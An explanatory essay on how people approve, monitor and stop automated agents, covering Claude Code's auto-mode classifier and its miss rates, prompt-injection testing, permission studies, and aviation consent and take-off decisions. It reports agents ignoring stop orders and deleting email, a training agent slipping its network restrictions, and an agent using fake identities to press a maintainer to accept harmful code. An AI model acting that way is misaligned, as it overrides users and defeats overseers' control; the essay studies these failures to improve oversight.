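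The volunteers made only twelve decisions, so they had little chance to become habituated, and half the requests were unsafe, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. They still approved most of the unsafe actions when they saw only a short description. Another minute would have helped them little, because the evidence wasn't on the screen. This failure is separate from those caused by hurry and repetition, but checking late contributes to it, because by the final step the harm depends on choices the agent made several steps earlier.

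Showing more information has a much clearer benefit than rearranging it. Between the last two versions, which contain the same facts, unsafe approvals fell by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

Better prompts also take longer to read. At 100 prompts a day, the ordinary version would take about 27 minutes and the best one about 55. Volunteers who saw the fuller versions rated the work as considerably more demanding. An improvement that works for 12 decisions could therefore make a busy developer more likely to turn prompts off, unless the agent also asks less often.

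### A second model as the reviewer

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a second language model that decides whether an action may run. Read-only actions and edits inside the project mostly skip it, because users can review and reverse the edits through version control. According to Anthropic, other actions, including most shell commands, go through two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding.

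The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, approval prompts go back to the user. The user then decides the cases that the agent and the classifier couldn't resolve, possibly after hours of not paying attention.

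Adding the second stage reduces false stops but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the full system blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the full system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

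In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic conceded that this version was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Anthropic also had a model grade the severity of any harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety pipeline had flagged these sessions, and they came from accounts that had agreed to share data. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

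These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose that, out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, the pipeline flagged 100 manual ones and 300 automatic ones. At the same percentages, about six manual sessions and seven automatic ones would be harmful. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind the pipeline flagged.

Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious harm. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the tester study is stronger evidence because both reviewers judged the same commands.

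Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test its models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. But with permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any automated check could stop a malicious software package whose instructions look like a normal step in running tests.

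By November 2026, terminal sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default. Developers who want to approve each command now have to choose manual mode.

### Rules written in advance

Another way to avoid a hurried or habitual answer is to decide what to allow before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The task required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, or actions beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

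One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
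| Model allows or asks | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Rules written in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s, including writing the rules |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who judged every action and 14.5 points less than the second group. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the results from the original sample were similar.

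Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent proposed an action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. These participants approved 67% of the overreach actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. Part of that gap may exist because "never" rules had already removed the actions that people felt most strongly about. That can't explain why more overreach went ahead in total, and the reason is unclear from Yan's data.

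The experiment also allows a rare comparison of the same people's early and late answers. Before the simulated day, participants said how an assistant should handle several kinds of action. Later, the agent asked for permission to take 56 overreach actions that they had said it should never take, and they approved 24 of them. Some people may have changed their minds because of a missing reminder and not because of the timing. The early questions included a note that the user hadn't requested the action, while the later prompts had only a short description such as "Read your recent bank transactions".

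In the second group, the model referred all 7 overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also 3 actions the task required. Auto mode in Claude Code works more like this, because it normally blocks a risky action and lets the agent look for another route.

Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter either. Those who saw 10 prompts approved slightly more of the overreach than those who saw 18. The session was too short to show what happens after weeks of use, but the result is evidence against the idea that asking less often is enough to restore attention. People who judged every action spent about 8 seconds on each, half the median time for an ordinary prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

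Overreach isn't always harmful, and some participants may have been glad of the $12 travel insurance. Most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which also counted as overreach. The results measure how well people kept the agent to its task, and failing at that is less serious than failing to stop a disaster.

### When the files are already gone

Accidents have happened when these checks failed or never took place. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the command line treats that symbol as shorthand for the directory.

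User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the agent acted under automatic approval, often because the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the user saw a prompt that didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, the prompt might show "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can run any code in the file. A few reports involved both problems.

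These counts can't show how often prompts prevent damage, since a user who refuses a bad command has little reason to report it. They do suggest that in reported accidents, a missing check is more common than a poorly informed one. Repeated prompts may add to this problem over time, as people tire of them and get rid of them.

In reports that showed when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately. Yet 40% of the cases with known outcomes involved permanent loss, so many people noticed just after the harm had become irreversible. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also lets the agent inspect and undo its own work, which the agent did in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. Holding changes back can't protect a password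 that the agent has already read and sent elsewhere, so the system still asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

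## Stopping an AI agent that is already acting

An agent waits at an approval gate until the user answers. But if it already has permission, or never asked for it, the user's only remaining check is to stop it while it works, and the longer the user takes, the more it does.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported that an AI agent had started clearing out her email and kept going after she told it to stop. She ran the agent, an open-source program called OpenClaw, on a Mac mini and sent it instructions by chat message from her phone.

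Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the chat. Yue had told the agent, "Check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and had instructed it to do nothing until she said so. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, the agent was archiving old mail from other accounts when she gave these instructions.

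At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a note about looping until everything old was gone. Yue then ran to the Mac mini. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her later message to the agent, saying she couldn't stop it until she killed all the processes on the machine. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she could probably recover the emails. The Daily Star also mentions an engineer whose OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 unwanted messages, which are much harder to take back.

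Yue blamed compaction, in which OpenClaw replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Her inbox was big enough to trigger this, and she said the agent lost her instruction as a result. She called the episode a "rookie mistake". The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which had made her overconfident.

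This explanation rests on Yue's own account, although it fits OpenClaw's documentation on compaction. The agent's reply is only weak evidence against it. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," but her question had just restated the instruction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also warn that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour.

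Either way, Yue's approval gate was only a sentence in the text the model was reading. In Claude Code's manual mode, a separate program holds back most risky actions, so the gate doesn't depend on the model retaining an instruction.

Compaction doesn't explain why the stop messages failed, since Yue had only just sent them. OpenClaw's (2026) release notes for version 2026.2.24 add "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list of phrases that halt the agent, which suggests that neither worked as a stop command when she typed it. The phrase must still be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" may not count even now. Someone watching her email disappear is unlikely to remember the approved wording, and a stop button would spare her from having to.

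### How much happens before a stop takes effect

A single deletion has one point of no return. A running agent passes a new one with each irreversible action, so a late stop can still prevent some of the harm. Counting from the first unwanted action,

actions completed = rate of action × (time to notice + time to decide + time for the order to take effect),

unless the agent runs out of things to do first.

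Suppose an agent trashes two emails a second. The user notices after 60 seconds, takes 10 seconds to decide, and sends a stop order that takes effect 20 seconds later. By then the agent has trashed 2 × 90 = 180 emails. The table shows how this total changes if one of these numbers changes.

| Change | Total delay | Emails trashed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 s | 180 |
| The order takes effect at once | 70 s | 140 |
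| The user notices in half the time | 60 s | 120 |
| The agent works at half the speed | 90 s | 90 |

A perfect stop button saves 40 emails, while slowing the agent down saves 90. Slowing the agent helps less if the user notices only after a certain number of emails have disappeared, because a slower agent takes longer to reach that number and so she notices later.

The same calculation gives the longest delay the user can tolerate. If she can accept losing 20 emails, she has 10 seconds in total, and deciding whether to stop the agent would take all of that time. A stop order can't protect her at that rate, so she needs an approval gate or a way to undo the damage.

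Nobody has published how fast Yue's agent worked. If it removed one email a second, she would have lost about 120 in the roughly two minutes between her first and third orders to stop.

A rate is also misleading when one command does a lot. If an agent deletes 1,240 files with a single command, the deletion may finish before the user has read the first line of output.

Noticing a problem is often the slowest part of stopping an agent, because users give agents work so they can do something else. Even a user who is watching may fall behind. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce actions and text faster than people can meaningfully review them. They accept that watching an agent live can help people spot mistakes early, but think it often demands more than users can manage. Their position paper draws on other people's research and doesn't measure how far behind users fall.

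### What the 35 seconds leave out

AI companies also have to stop agents, including some that run inside their own research systems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for this, which can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of "a decision to intervene". In that time, the agent that trashes two emails a second could trash up to 70 more.

Before a model produces more output for a job, the computers that run it check whether the job still has permission, and refuse if someone has ordered it to stop. A cache, or temporary store, in the permission system delays the stop, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room, the stopping system, breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests until it works again, which also stops the agents.

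The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do, which can be long. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it 3 minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

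The agent therefore had about 162 minutes to act. If the employee had ordered a stop on acknowledging the alert, and the order had taken 35 seconds, the agent would have had less than 16 minutes. Nearly all of that time would have passed before the employee acknowledged the alert.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's August 2026 procedures required an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring tools detecting something worrying. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the run. This meant stopping when they were unsure, but it still allowed an hour between detection and the order to pause. In September the alert and the acknowledgement came quickly, yet the run continued for five times the 30 minutes that staff had to clear an alert.

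Control Room can also pause a job without waiting for a person. Other models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training and pause the job if the risk looks serious enough. This removes the human delay but causes some false stops.

Stopping a model's output may not stop everything the model has started. If an agent has launched a program that deletes old emails in a loop, the program could keep running without further output from the model. Yue ended her incident by killing every process on the computer, which would also have stopped such a loop.

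### Judging a run before it ends

To stop an agent in time, a supervisor has to recognise that something is going wrong before the outcome is known. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compared this with diagnosing a failure afterwards. The supervisors and agents were both AI models, and the agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock records for a simulated online shop.

In the live test, a supervisor followed a recorded run without knowing how it would end, and saw each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, just before it happened. The supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it with a different one, but could intervene only once per run. In the hindsight test, the supervisor read the complete run, knew that it had failed, and could replace any one step.

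Canale and Soulis then restored the shop to its state just before the chosen step, made the replacement, and let the original agent continue from there five times. Because agents sometimes recover on their own, they also ran five continuations with the original action. If the agent succeeded four times out of five with the replacement and once out of five without it, the supervisor scored 80 − 20 = 60 points. Four models took both tests on the same 62 failed runs.

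| Supervisor | Score with hindsight | Score live |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |

Only the drop for GPT-6.1 Sol was statistically significant. Sol did spot trouble, intervening in all 62 failing runs and in only 3 of the 25 runs that were going to succeed. But it tended to step in too early, on average about a third of the way through the irreversible actions or the run as a whole. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step it picked with hindsight. Four times out of five, it made the agent read a document or an order, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later.

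Intervening at the end also hurt performance. When Canale and Soulis made Sol correct each failed run at its final step, its score with hindsight fell from 45.2 to 28.1. One action at the end can't correct several wrong refunds. The model and the runs were the same and there was no countdown, so this is unusually clean evidence that a late check can be worse because of its position in the run.

The scores themselves don't carry over to people. The simulation waited for every answer, and the models had no reason to become bored or tired over hundreds of checks. Most runs were also heading for failure, whereas people supervising real agents see mostly harmless actions and may stop paying attention.

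A person watching a live run faces a similar problem. They also lack hindsight, and can step in too early to prevent a mistake or too late to repair it. Someone who explains past accidents well may therefore be a poor choice to watch for the next one. Only one of the four models showed a clear gap, so the result is a reason to test human supervisors on live runs but does not yet establish anything about them.

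The two best live supervisors also wrote the most at each check. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged about 5,900 tokens (short pieces of text) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that took only the live test, averaged about 8,700, compared with about 1,000 for Sol. Five supervisors are too few to show that the extra reasoning caused the better scores. If it did, getting those scores would mean making the agent wait while the supervisor reasons.

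### A reviewer who refused

People sometimes catch a harmful action at the last check. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed harmful code to a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

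The maintainer had help. AISI credits a member of the public who was suspicious of the code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer about the code.

The conditions were good for a late check. Proposed code changes go through an approval gate, so the harmful code stayed out of the project while people examined it. The agent could apply social pressure but couldn't set a deadline. The maintainer also had no history with the agent, whereas Yue had come to trust hers after weeks of good work.

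One success doesn't show how often reviewers catch such code, and the cases they miss are less likely to become public. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

AISI itself was slower to stop the agents. The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July, but the institute's security monitoring detected it only on the morning of the 28th. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and ended all the runs within an hour. The activity may therefore have gone unnoticed for up to three days. AISI had relied on general security monitoring, and is now introducing a system that monitors each evaluation as it runs and can block actions outside the evaluation's scope.

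## Pilots asked to approve what the automation proposes

The maintainer who refused the agent's code could leave the request open while other people reviewed it. Airline pilots also approve or refuse what a machine proposes, but an aircraft at 300 knots covers five nautical miles a minute while they decide.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well pilots judge actions proposed by automation. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control instructions to follow a certain route, altitude or speed. The clearances arrived by data link, as digital messages instead of speech. Under management by consent, the automation could carry them out only if the pilot agreed. Each descent contained a different conflict, and a pilot who noticed it could refuse the proposed action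 or step in.

### Two ways a proposal can be wrong

Some of the conflicts were in the clearance itself. Olson and Sarter (1999) call these goal conflicts in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. A goal can be impossible, as when a controller tells an aircraft at 11,000 feet to "descend" to 13,000. A goal can also be possible but inappropriate because it breaks a regulation or another restriction on the flight.

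In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the job in an undesirable way. Olson's *Risks of Cockpit Automation* gives an example from the 757's flight management computer, which stores the planned route and the altitude limits along it. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, the computer deletes the altitude limits. Its designers assumed that a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction, which requires a new descent path. But if the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the old limits still apply, and a pilot who doesn't notice the deletion may break one.

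The equivalent for the user with 1,240 old files would be an agent that deletes the right folder and also empties the recycle bin. She wanted the folder deleted and would have no particular reason to look for another action.

### Why pilots missed the extra action

The pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment often missed conflicts, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, most of all when the automation did more than they expected.

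According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits have largely stopped scanning all the instruments. Instead, they look at the indications that should change if the system is doing what they expect. After a runway change, for example, a pilot might check that the new runway appears in the computer. If the automation hasn't entered it, the check fails and the pilot investigates. If the automation has entered the runway but also deleted the altitude limits, the check still succeeds, and the pilot may not notice the deletion.

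The flight management computer makes a wider search difficult because it shows only a small part of its data at a time. A pilot has to realise that a piece of information matters and then remember which page it is on. Olson reports that in one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened a page containing the evidence of an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

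More time would help a pilot who was about to open the right page, but would do little for one who had already checked the runway and was satisfied. Time pressure and poor feedback are therefore separate problems, although they can combine, because a hurried pilot is probably more likely to stop after the first reassuring check.

Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), appears to cover the same experiment and adds that high trust in air traffic control made detection worse. This makes sense for goal conflicts, since a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question an odd clearance. Low trust in the automation also made detection worse, which is more surprising because distrust ought to make people check. Perhaps pilots who understood the automation poorly both trusted it less and knew less about what to look for. The experiment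 also compared text with graphic displays, but the dissertation's summary doesn't list display format among the factors in poor detection.

Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their current type of aircraft were less likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the automation than those with fewer or more hours. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but had not yet seen enough unusual situations to replace it. A second pilot may not help much. Olson cites research in which the second crew member caught relatively few errors because both people understood the situation in a similar way.

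The experiment tested approval more directly than most of the laboratory studies of AI advice, and its participants were professionals doing a familiar job, but there were only thirty of them. Each descent had its own conflict, so some of the gap between goal and implementation conflicts could reflect how hard those particular scenarios were. Because every descent contained a conflict, the frequent errors may have made the pilots more alert than usual, as in the laboratory studies.

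Similar mistakes have occurred outside the simulator. *CPDLC Gotcha* (Shieff, 2023) describes 20 cases in 2022 in which aircraft leaving Teterboro Airport, near New York, deviated from their clearances after data-link messages changed part of their routes. The crews hadn't reloaded the full departure procedure into the computer by hand, as they needed to. The automation did less than they seem to have assumed, so pilots can also miss conflicts of this kind. Shieff doesn't say how many crews handled such messages correctly, so the count doesn't show how common the mistake is.

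### When loading the clearance is automatic

The experiment also tested a system that automatically loaded data-link clearances into the aircraft's computers. This saves work and could prevent typing errors, but pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them.

Missing the conflict then made it harder for pilots to intervene. When the aircraft unexpectedly began to climb, pilots who didn't know their current altitude responded late or tried to fix the wrong problem. Some began troubleshooting an autopilot that they presumed was faulty but that was carrying out a clearance they had accepted.

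A pilot who enters an altitude by hand has to read it, and may compare it with the current one. Automatic loading removes that step, so the pilot's main chance to catch the error comes when the system asks for consent. Designers could have the system ask the pilot to confirm the direction of the change as well as the target altitude. A message such as "Climb 2,000 feet to 13,000" would make the mistake much easier to see than "13,000" alone.

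### Wanting control and having it

The pilots in *Automation management strategies* preferred consent mainly because they wanted control. Many had reason to want it, since 78.2% said automation had surprised them at some point. But a pilot who approves a clearance without noticing what it will do has little control over the result.

The surveyed pilots' preference for consent weakened under high workload or time pressure, and cockpit automation can increase both when pilots are already busy. Olson explains that automation tends to reduce work during cruise, when there is little to do, and add work during departure and arrival, when controllers often change routes and altitudes and the crew must enter each change. Requests for consent therefore come mostly when pilots have the least attention to spare.

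Switching to management by exception would remove many of those requests, but pilots would then have to correct the automation after it had started to act. Substantial numbers of the surveyed pilots said that overriding it was too difficult, too easy, or both. Olson also cites survey results in which more than 75% of reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. Reprogramming takes several steps, and a pilot may have to do it while the aircraft is going the wrong way.

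People's preferences don't reliably indicate which arrangement works better. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment in which people worked with drones to identify targets, participants performed better and felt less stressed at the two higher levels of autonomy than at the two lower ones. They were slightly more stressed when the drones acted unless vetoed than when the drones waited for consent. One participant disliked the drone making choices and wrote, "I [would] rather confirm first before the drone does." Overall performance can improve even if people miss the rare serious error, so these results don't show which arrangement is safer.

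### Too early to justify, too late to help

Management by exception also requires the person to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods studied this decision in the late 1990s, when aviation planners were considering a system called free flight. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would intervene only if something went wrong.

No such system existed yet, so Dekker and Woods wrote incidents that could happen in one. They invited four working air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher, who plans and follows flights for an airline. The participants studied mock pages from future handbooks, then solved the incidents together, marking aircraft movements on still pictures of a radar display. They had no firm time limit.

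In the incident the paper describes in detail, two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft lost its radio. It had just reported that it was starting to climb, and the failure may also have affected its altitude reports and collision-avoidance equipment. Its last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but one participant pointed out that it could have reached 37,000 by then. Participants also disagreed about where it would go. One expected it to land at the nearest suitable airport, while another thought it would fly on and circle near its destination until its planned arrival time.

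A controller proposed taking direct control of all the incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. Others objected that suddenly taking on so many would cause "a mad scramble". Asking every crew to announce its moves in advance would have produced too many messages. Controlling only the front aircraft would have left those behind free to do something unexpected. Somebody suggested a general warning about the silent aircraft, but nobody could say what that aircraft would do. One controller finally asked whether they had to do anything.

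Dekker and Woods identify three linked choices for the controller: when to intervene, how many aircraft to control, and how much freedom to take from each. An early intervention has to cover many aircraft because nobody knows yet which ones are in danger. It slows traffic and may overload the controller, and pilots who can't see the reason for it may resist. A controller who waits can see more clearly which aircraft are affected, but has time to give detailed orders to only a few. The controller must then take over a situation that is already getting worse, with some aircraft under direct control and others still choosing their own routes.

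This study set no time limit, which makes it especially useful for separating the effects of placing a human check late from those of time pressure. The participants could talk for as long as they liked and still found no good option, so hurry during the exercise can't explain their difficulty. They could get the information they needed only as the useful options disappeared.

For the same reason, the study can't show how quickly an intervention loses its value or how often controllers would mistime it. Its six participants worked as one group and were new to the rules. Dekker and Woods report the same dilemma in related sessions involving thunderstorms, turbulence and a loss of cabin pressure. They expect practice to help only marginally, but they did not test this by training people over time.

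Controllers might even learn the wrong lesson from practice. After a late intervention and a close call, a controller may start to step in earlier. But stepping in early also makes it hard to tell whether the intervention was necessary, so the controller may eventually come to see it as excessive and wait longer again. A user who blocks an agent's action has a similar problem, because she may never find out whether she needed to block it.

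### Why an alarm doesn't settle it

A computer could watch the traffic and alert the controller when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Somebody must still decide how likely that has to be before the computer gives an alert, and how far ahead it should look. Suppose that five pairs of aircraft in a shift would really come too close, and that forecasts become more accurate as the aircraft approach each other.

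| Alarm sounds | Pairs flagged | False alarms | Real conflicts resolved in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes ahead | 50 | 45 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 minutes ahead | 20 | 15 | 4 of 5 |
| 2 minutes ahead | 6 | 1 | 2 of 5 |

The 10-minute alarm catches everything, but nine in ten alerts are false, and the controller may learn to ignore them. The 2-minute alarm is nearly always right but often comes too late. The 5-minute alarm has some of both problems. The alarm spares the controller from deciding when to act, but the designer must make that decision in advance, knowing less about the particular case.

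Dekker and Woods conclude that such alarms do nothing to resolve the dilemma. This seems too strong, since a better forecast could reduce the false alarms at 10 minutes without delaying the warning. But even a perfect forecast of each aircraft's current path would not show whether the controller needs to intervene. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, such as two aircraft on converging paths, from an exception, which arises when the people or machines responsible are not handling the anomaly well. If the two crews have already agreed which of them will turn, the controller has no reason to intervene, but an alarm based on distance and speed would still sound.

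An alarm also tends to give a person the whole problem at once, after the automation has been handling it alone. Olson describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at an altitude too high for the remaining three to maintain. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot used more and more control force to keep the wings level. The cockpit displays contained the information but did not draw attention to it or show how close the autopilot was to its limit. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the force needed to keep the aircraft level surprised them. The aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered.

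### Showing difficulty before asking for a decision

Dekker and Woods recommend that automation continuously show how much effort it needs to keep a situation under control, instead of sounding an alarm when it can no longer do so. The supervisor could then investigate the difficulty before taking over. Displays should show what may happen next and let the controller recognise unusual patterns at a glance. Controllers should also have options between leaving the aircraft alone and directing each one. In one exercise, controllers found it easier, and sufficient, to tell aircraft which area to avoid, which takes less time than giving each crew a new route.

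*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) studied how 32 professional pilots chose where to land when they couldn't reach their planned airport. It compared three versions of an AI system with having no AI. One version appeared only in an emergency and recommended up to three airports. Another made no recommendations but, throughout the flight, highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway. The third gave this continuous support during normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency.

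With continuous support, pilots thought more about factors that the system didn't cover. They also decided faster when the system gave recommendations as well, probably because they already knew something about the airports when the emergency began. Continuous support thus lets pilots do part of the work of understanding before they have to hurry. But faster decisions alone don't show that pilots caught more of the system's mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues found that events could disrupt the benefit.

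Current AI could also address a weakness largely built into older cockpit systems, which couldn't tell what a pilot was trying to achieve or ask about an ambiguous instruction. Olson describes an early attempt to fix this, the agenda manager, which inferred a pilot's goals from what the pilot said and did and compared them with the automation's goals. It was only partly successful. A current language model could ask, "Do you want to keep the altitude limits?" before changing the runway, which would alert the pilot to the unexpected deletion.

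The model would have to recognise that the deletion might matter, and the pilot would need time to read the question. Longer explanations could also backfire. Zhang and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that explanations often lead people, even experts, to trust AI blindly. Showing people the system's confidence has worked better, but only when the system is less confident in cases where it is more likely to be wrong.

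## Rejecting a take-off

The air traffic controllers in Dekker and Woods's study had to judge, in the middle of an incident, whether it was too early or too late to step in. Airline pilots face a similar choice when something goes wrong during take-off, but they know the cut-off, a speed called V1, before the aircraft starts to roll. Up to V1 a pilot can still stop on the runway, and beyond it the pilot should normally continue into the air, even with a failed engine. A take-off is therefore a kind of veto window that closes at V1, since the aircraft keeps accelerating unless somebody stops it.

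### What V1 fixes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* defines V1 as the highest speed at which a pilot can begin to stop and still come to rest on the remaining runway. The guide also defines it as the lowest speed at which an aircraft that has lost an engine can continue the take-off and reach a height of 35 feet by the end of the runway. A higher V1 makes continuing easier and stopping harder. For a given runway, crews typically use the one value at which stopping and continuing need the same distance.

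Pilots often call V1 the "decision speed", which the FAA considers misleading because a pilot must have noticed the problem, decided to stop and begun the first action, such as braking, by the time the aircraft reaches V1. The official calculation assumes that the engine fails at least one second before V1. It also allows some distance for the pilot to brake, cut the thrust and raise the wing panels that help slow the aircraft, but no distance for deciding whether to stop.

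Simple numbers show why. Suppose an aircraft reaches V1 at 250 feet per second, about 148 knots, and braking takes off 10 feet per second every second. It needs 250² / (2 × 10) = 3,125 feet to stop, and suppose that exactly 3,125 feet of runway remain. While the pilot hesitates, the aircraft covers more ground and gains another 6 feet per second every second. Then

distance needed = distance covered while hesitating + (speed when braking starts)² / (2 × deceleration).

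| Hesitation after V1 | Covered before braking | Braking distance | Total | Speed at the runway's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ft | 3,125 ft | 3,125 ft | 0 knots |
| 1 second | 253 ft | 3,277 ft | 3,530 ft | 53 knots |
| 2 seconds | 512 ft | 3,432 ft | 3,944 ft | 76 knots |
| 3 seconds | 777 ft | 3,591 ft | 4,368 ft | 93 knots |

If the pilot hesitates for two seconds, the aircraft runs off the end of the runway at 76 knots (87 miles per hour). An aircraft that brakes steadily uses three quarters of its stopping distance to lose the first half of its speed, so even a small shortage of runway leaves it moving fast.

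An aircraft that weighs less than the maximum for the runway has some distance to spare. The FAA still advises pilots to treat V1 as a limit however much runway seems to remain, because few airlines give crews the figures needed to calculate a later cut-off.

### How late stops turn out

The FAA estimates that crews reject about one take-off in 3,000. More than three quarters of these rejections begin at 80 knots or less, and they almost never cause an accident. Only about 2% begin above 120 knots, but these account for most overruns, in which the aircraft runs off the end of the runway. Among western-built jets, the FAA counted 97 overrun accidents and serious incidents between 1959 and 2003, or about one for every 1,500 rejections. If nearly all of these overruns followed rejections begun above 120 knots, roughly one in thirty such rejections ended in an overrun.

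In 55% of the 97 cases, the crew began to stop after V1. The FAA judges that about 52% of the aircraft could have continued and landed safely, although nobody can be certain. In one accident, the copilot's side window opened four knots above V1. The crew rejected the take-off, and the aircraft hit a blast fence and caught fire. An open window is alarming, but an aircraft can usually fly with one. The opposite mistake seems to be very rare. The FAA found virtually no commercial flights on which the crew chose to continue and the aircraft then couldn't fly.

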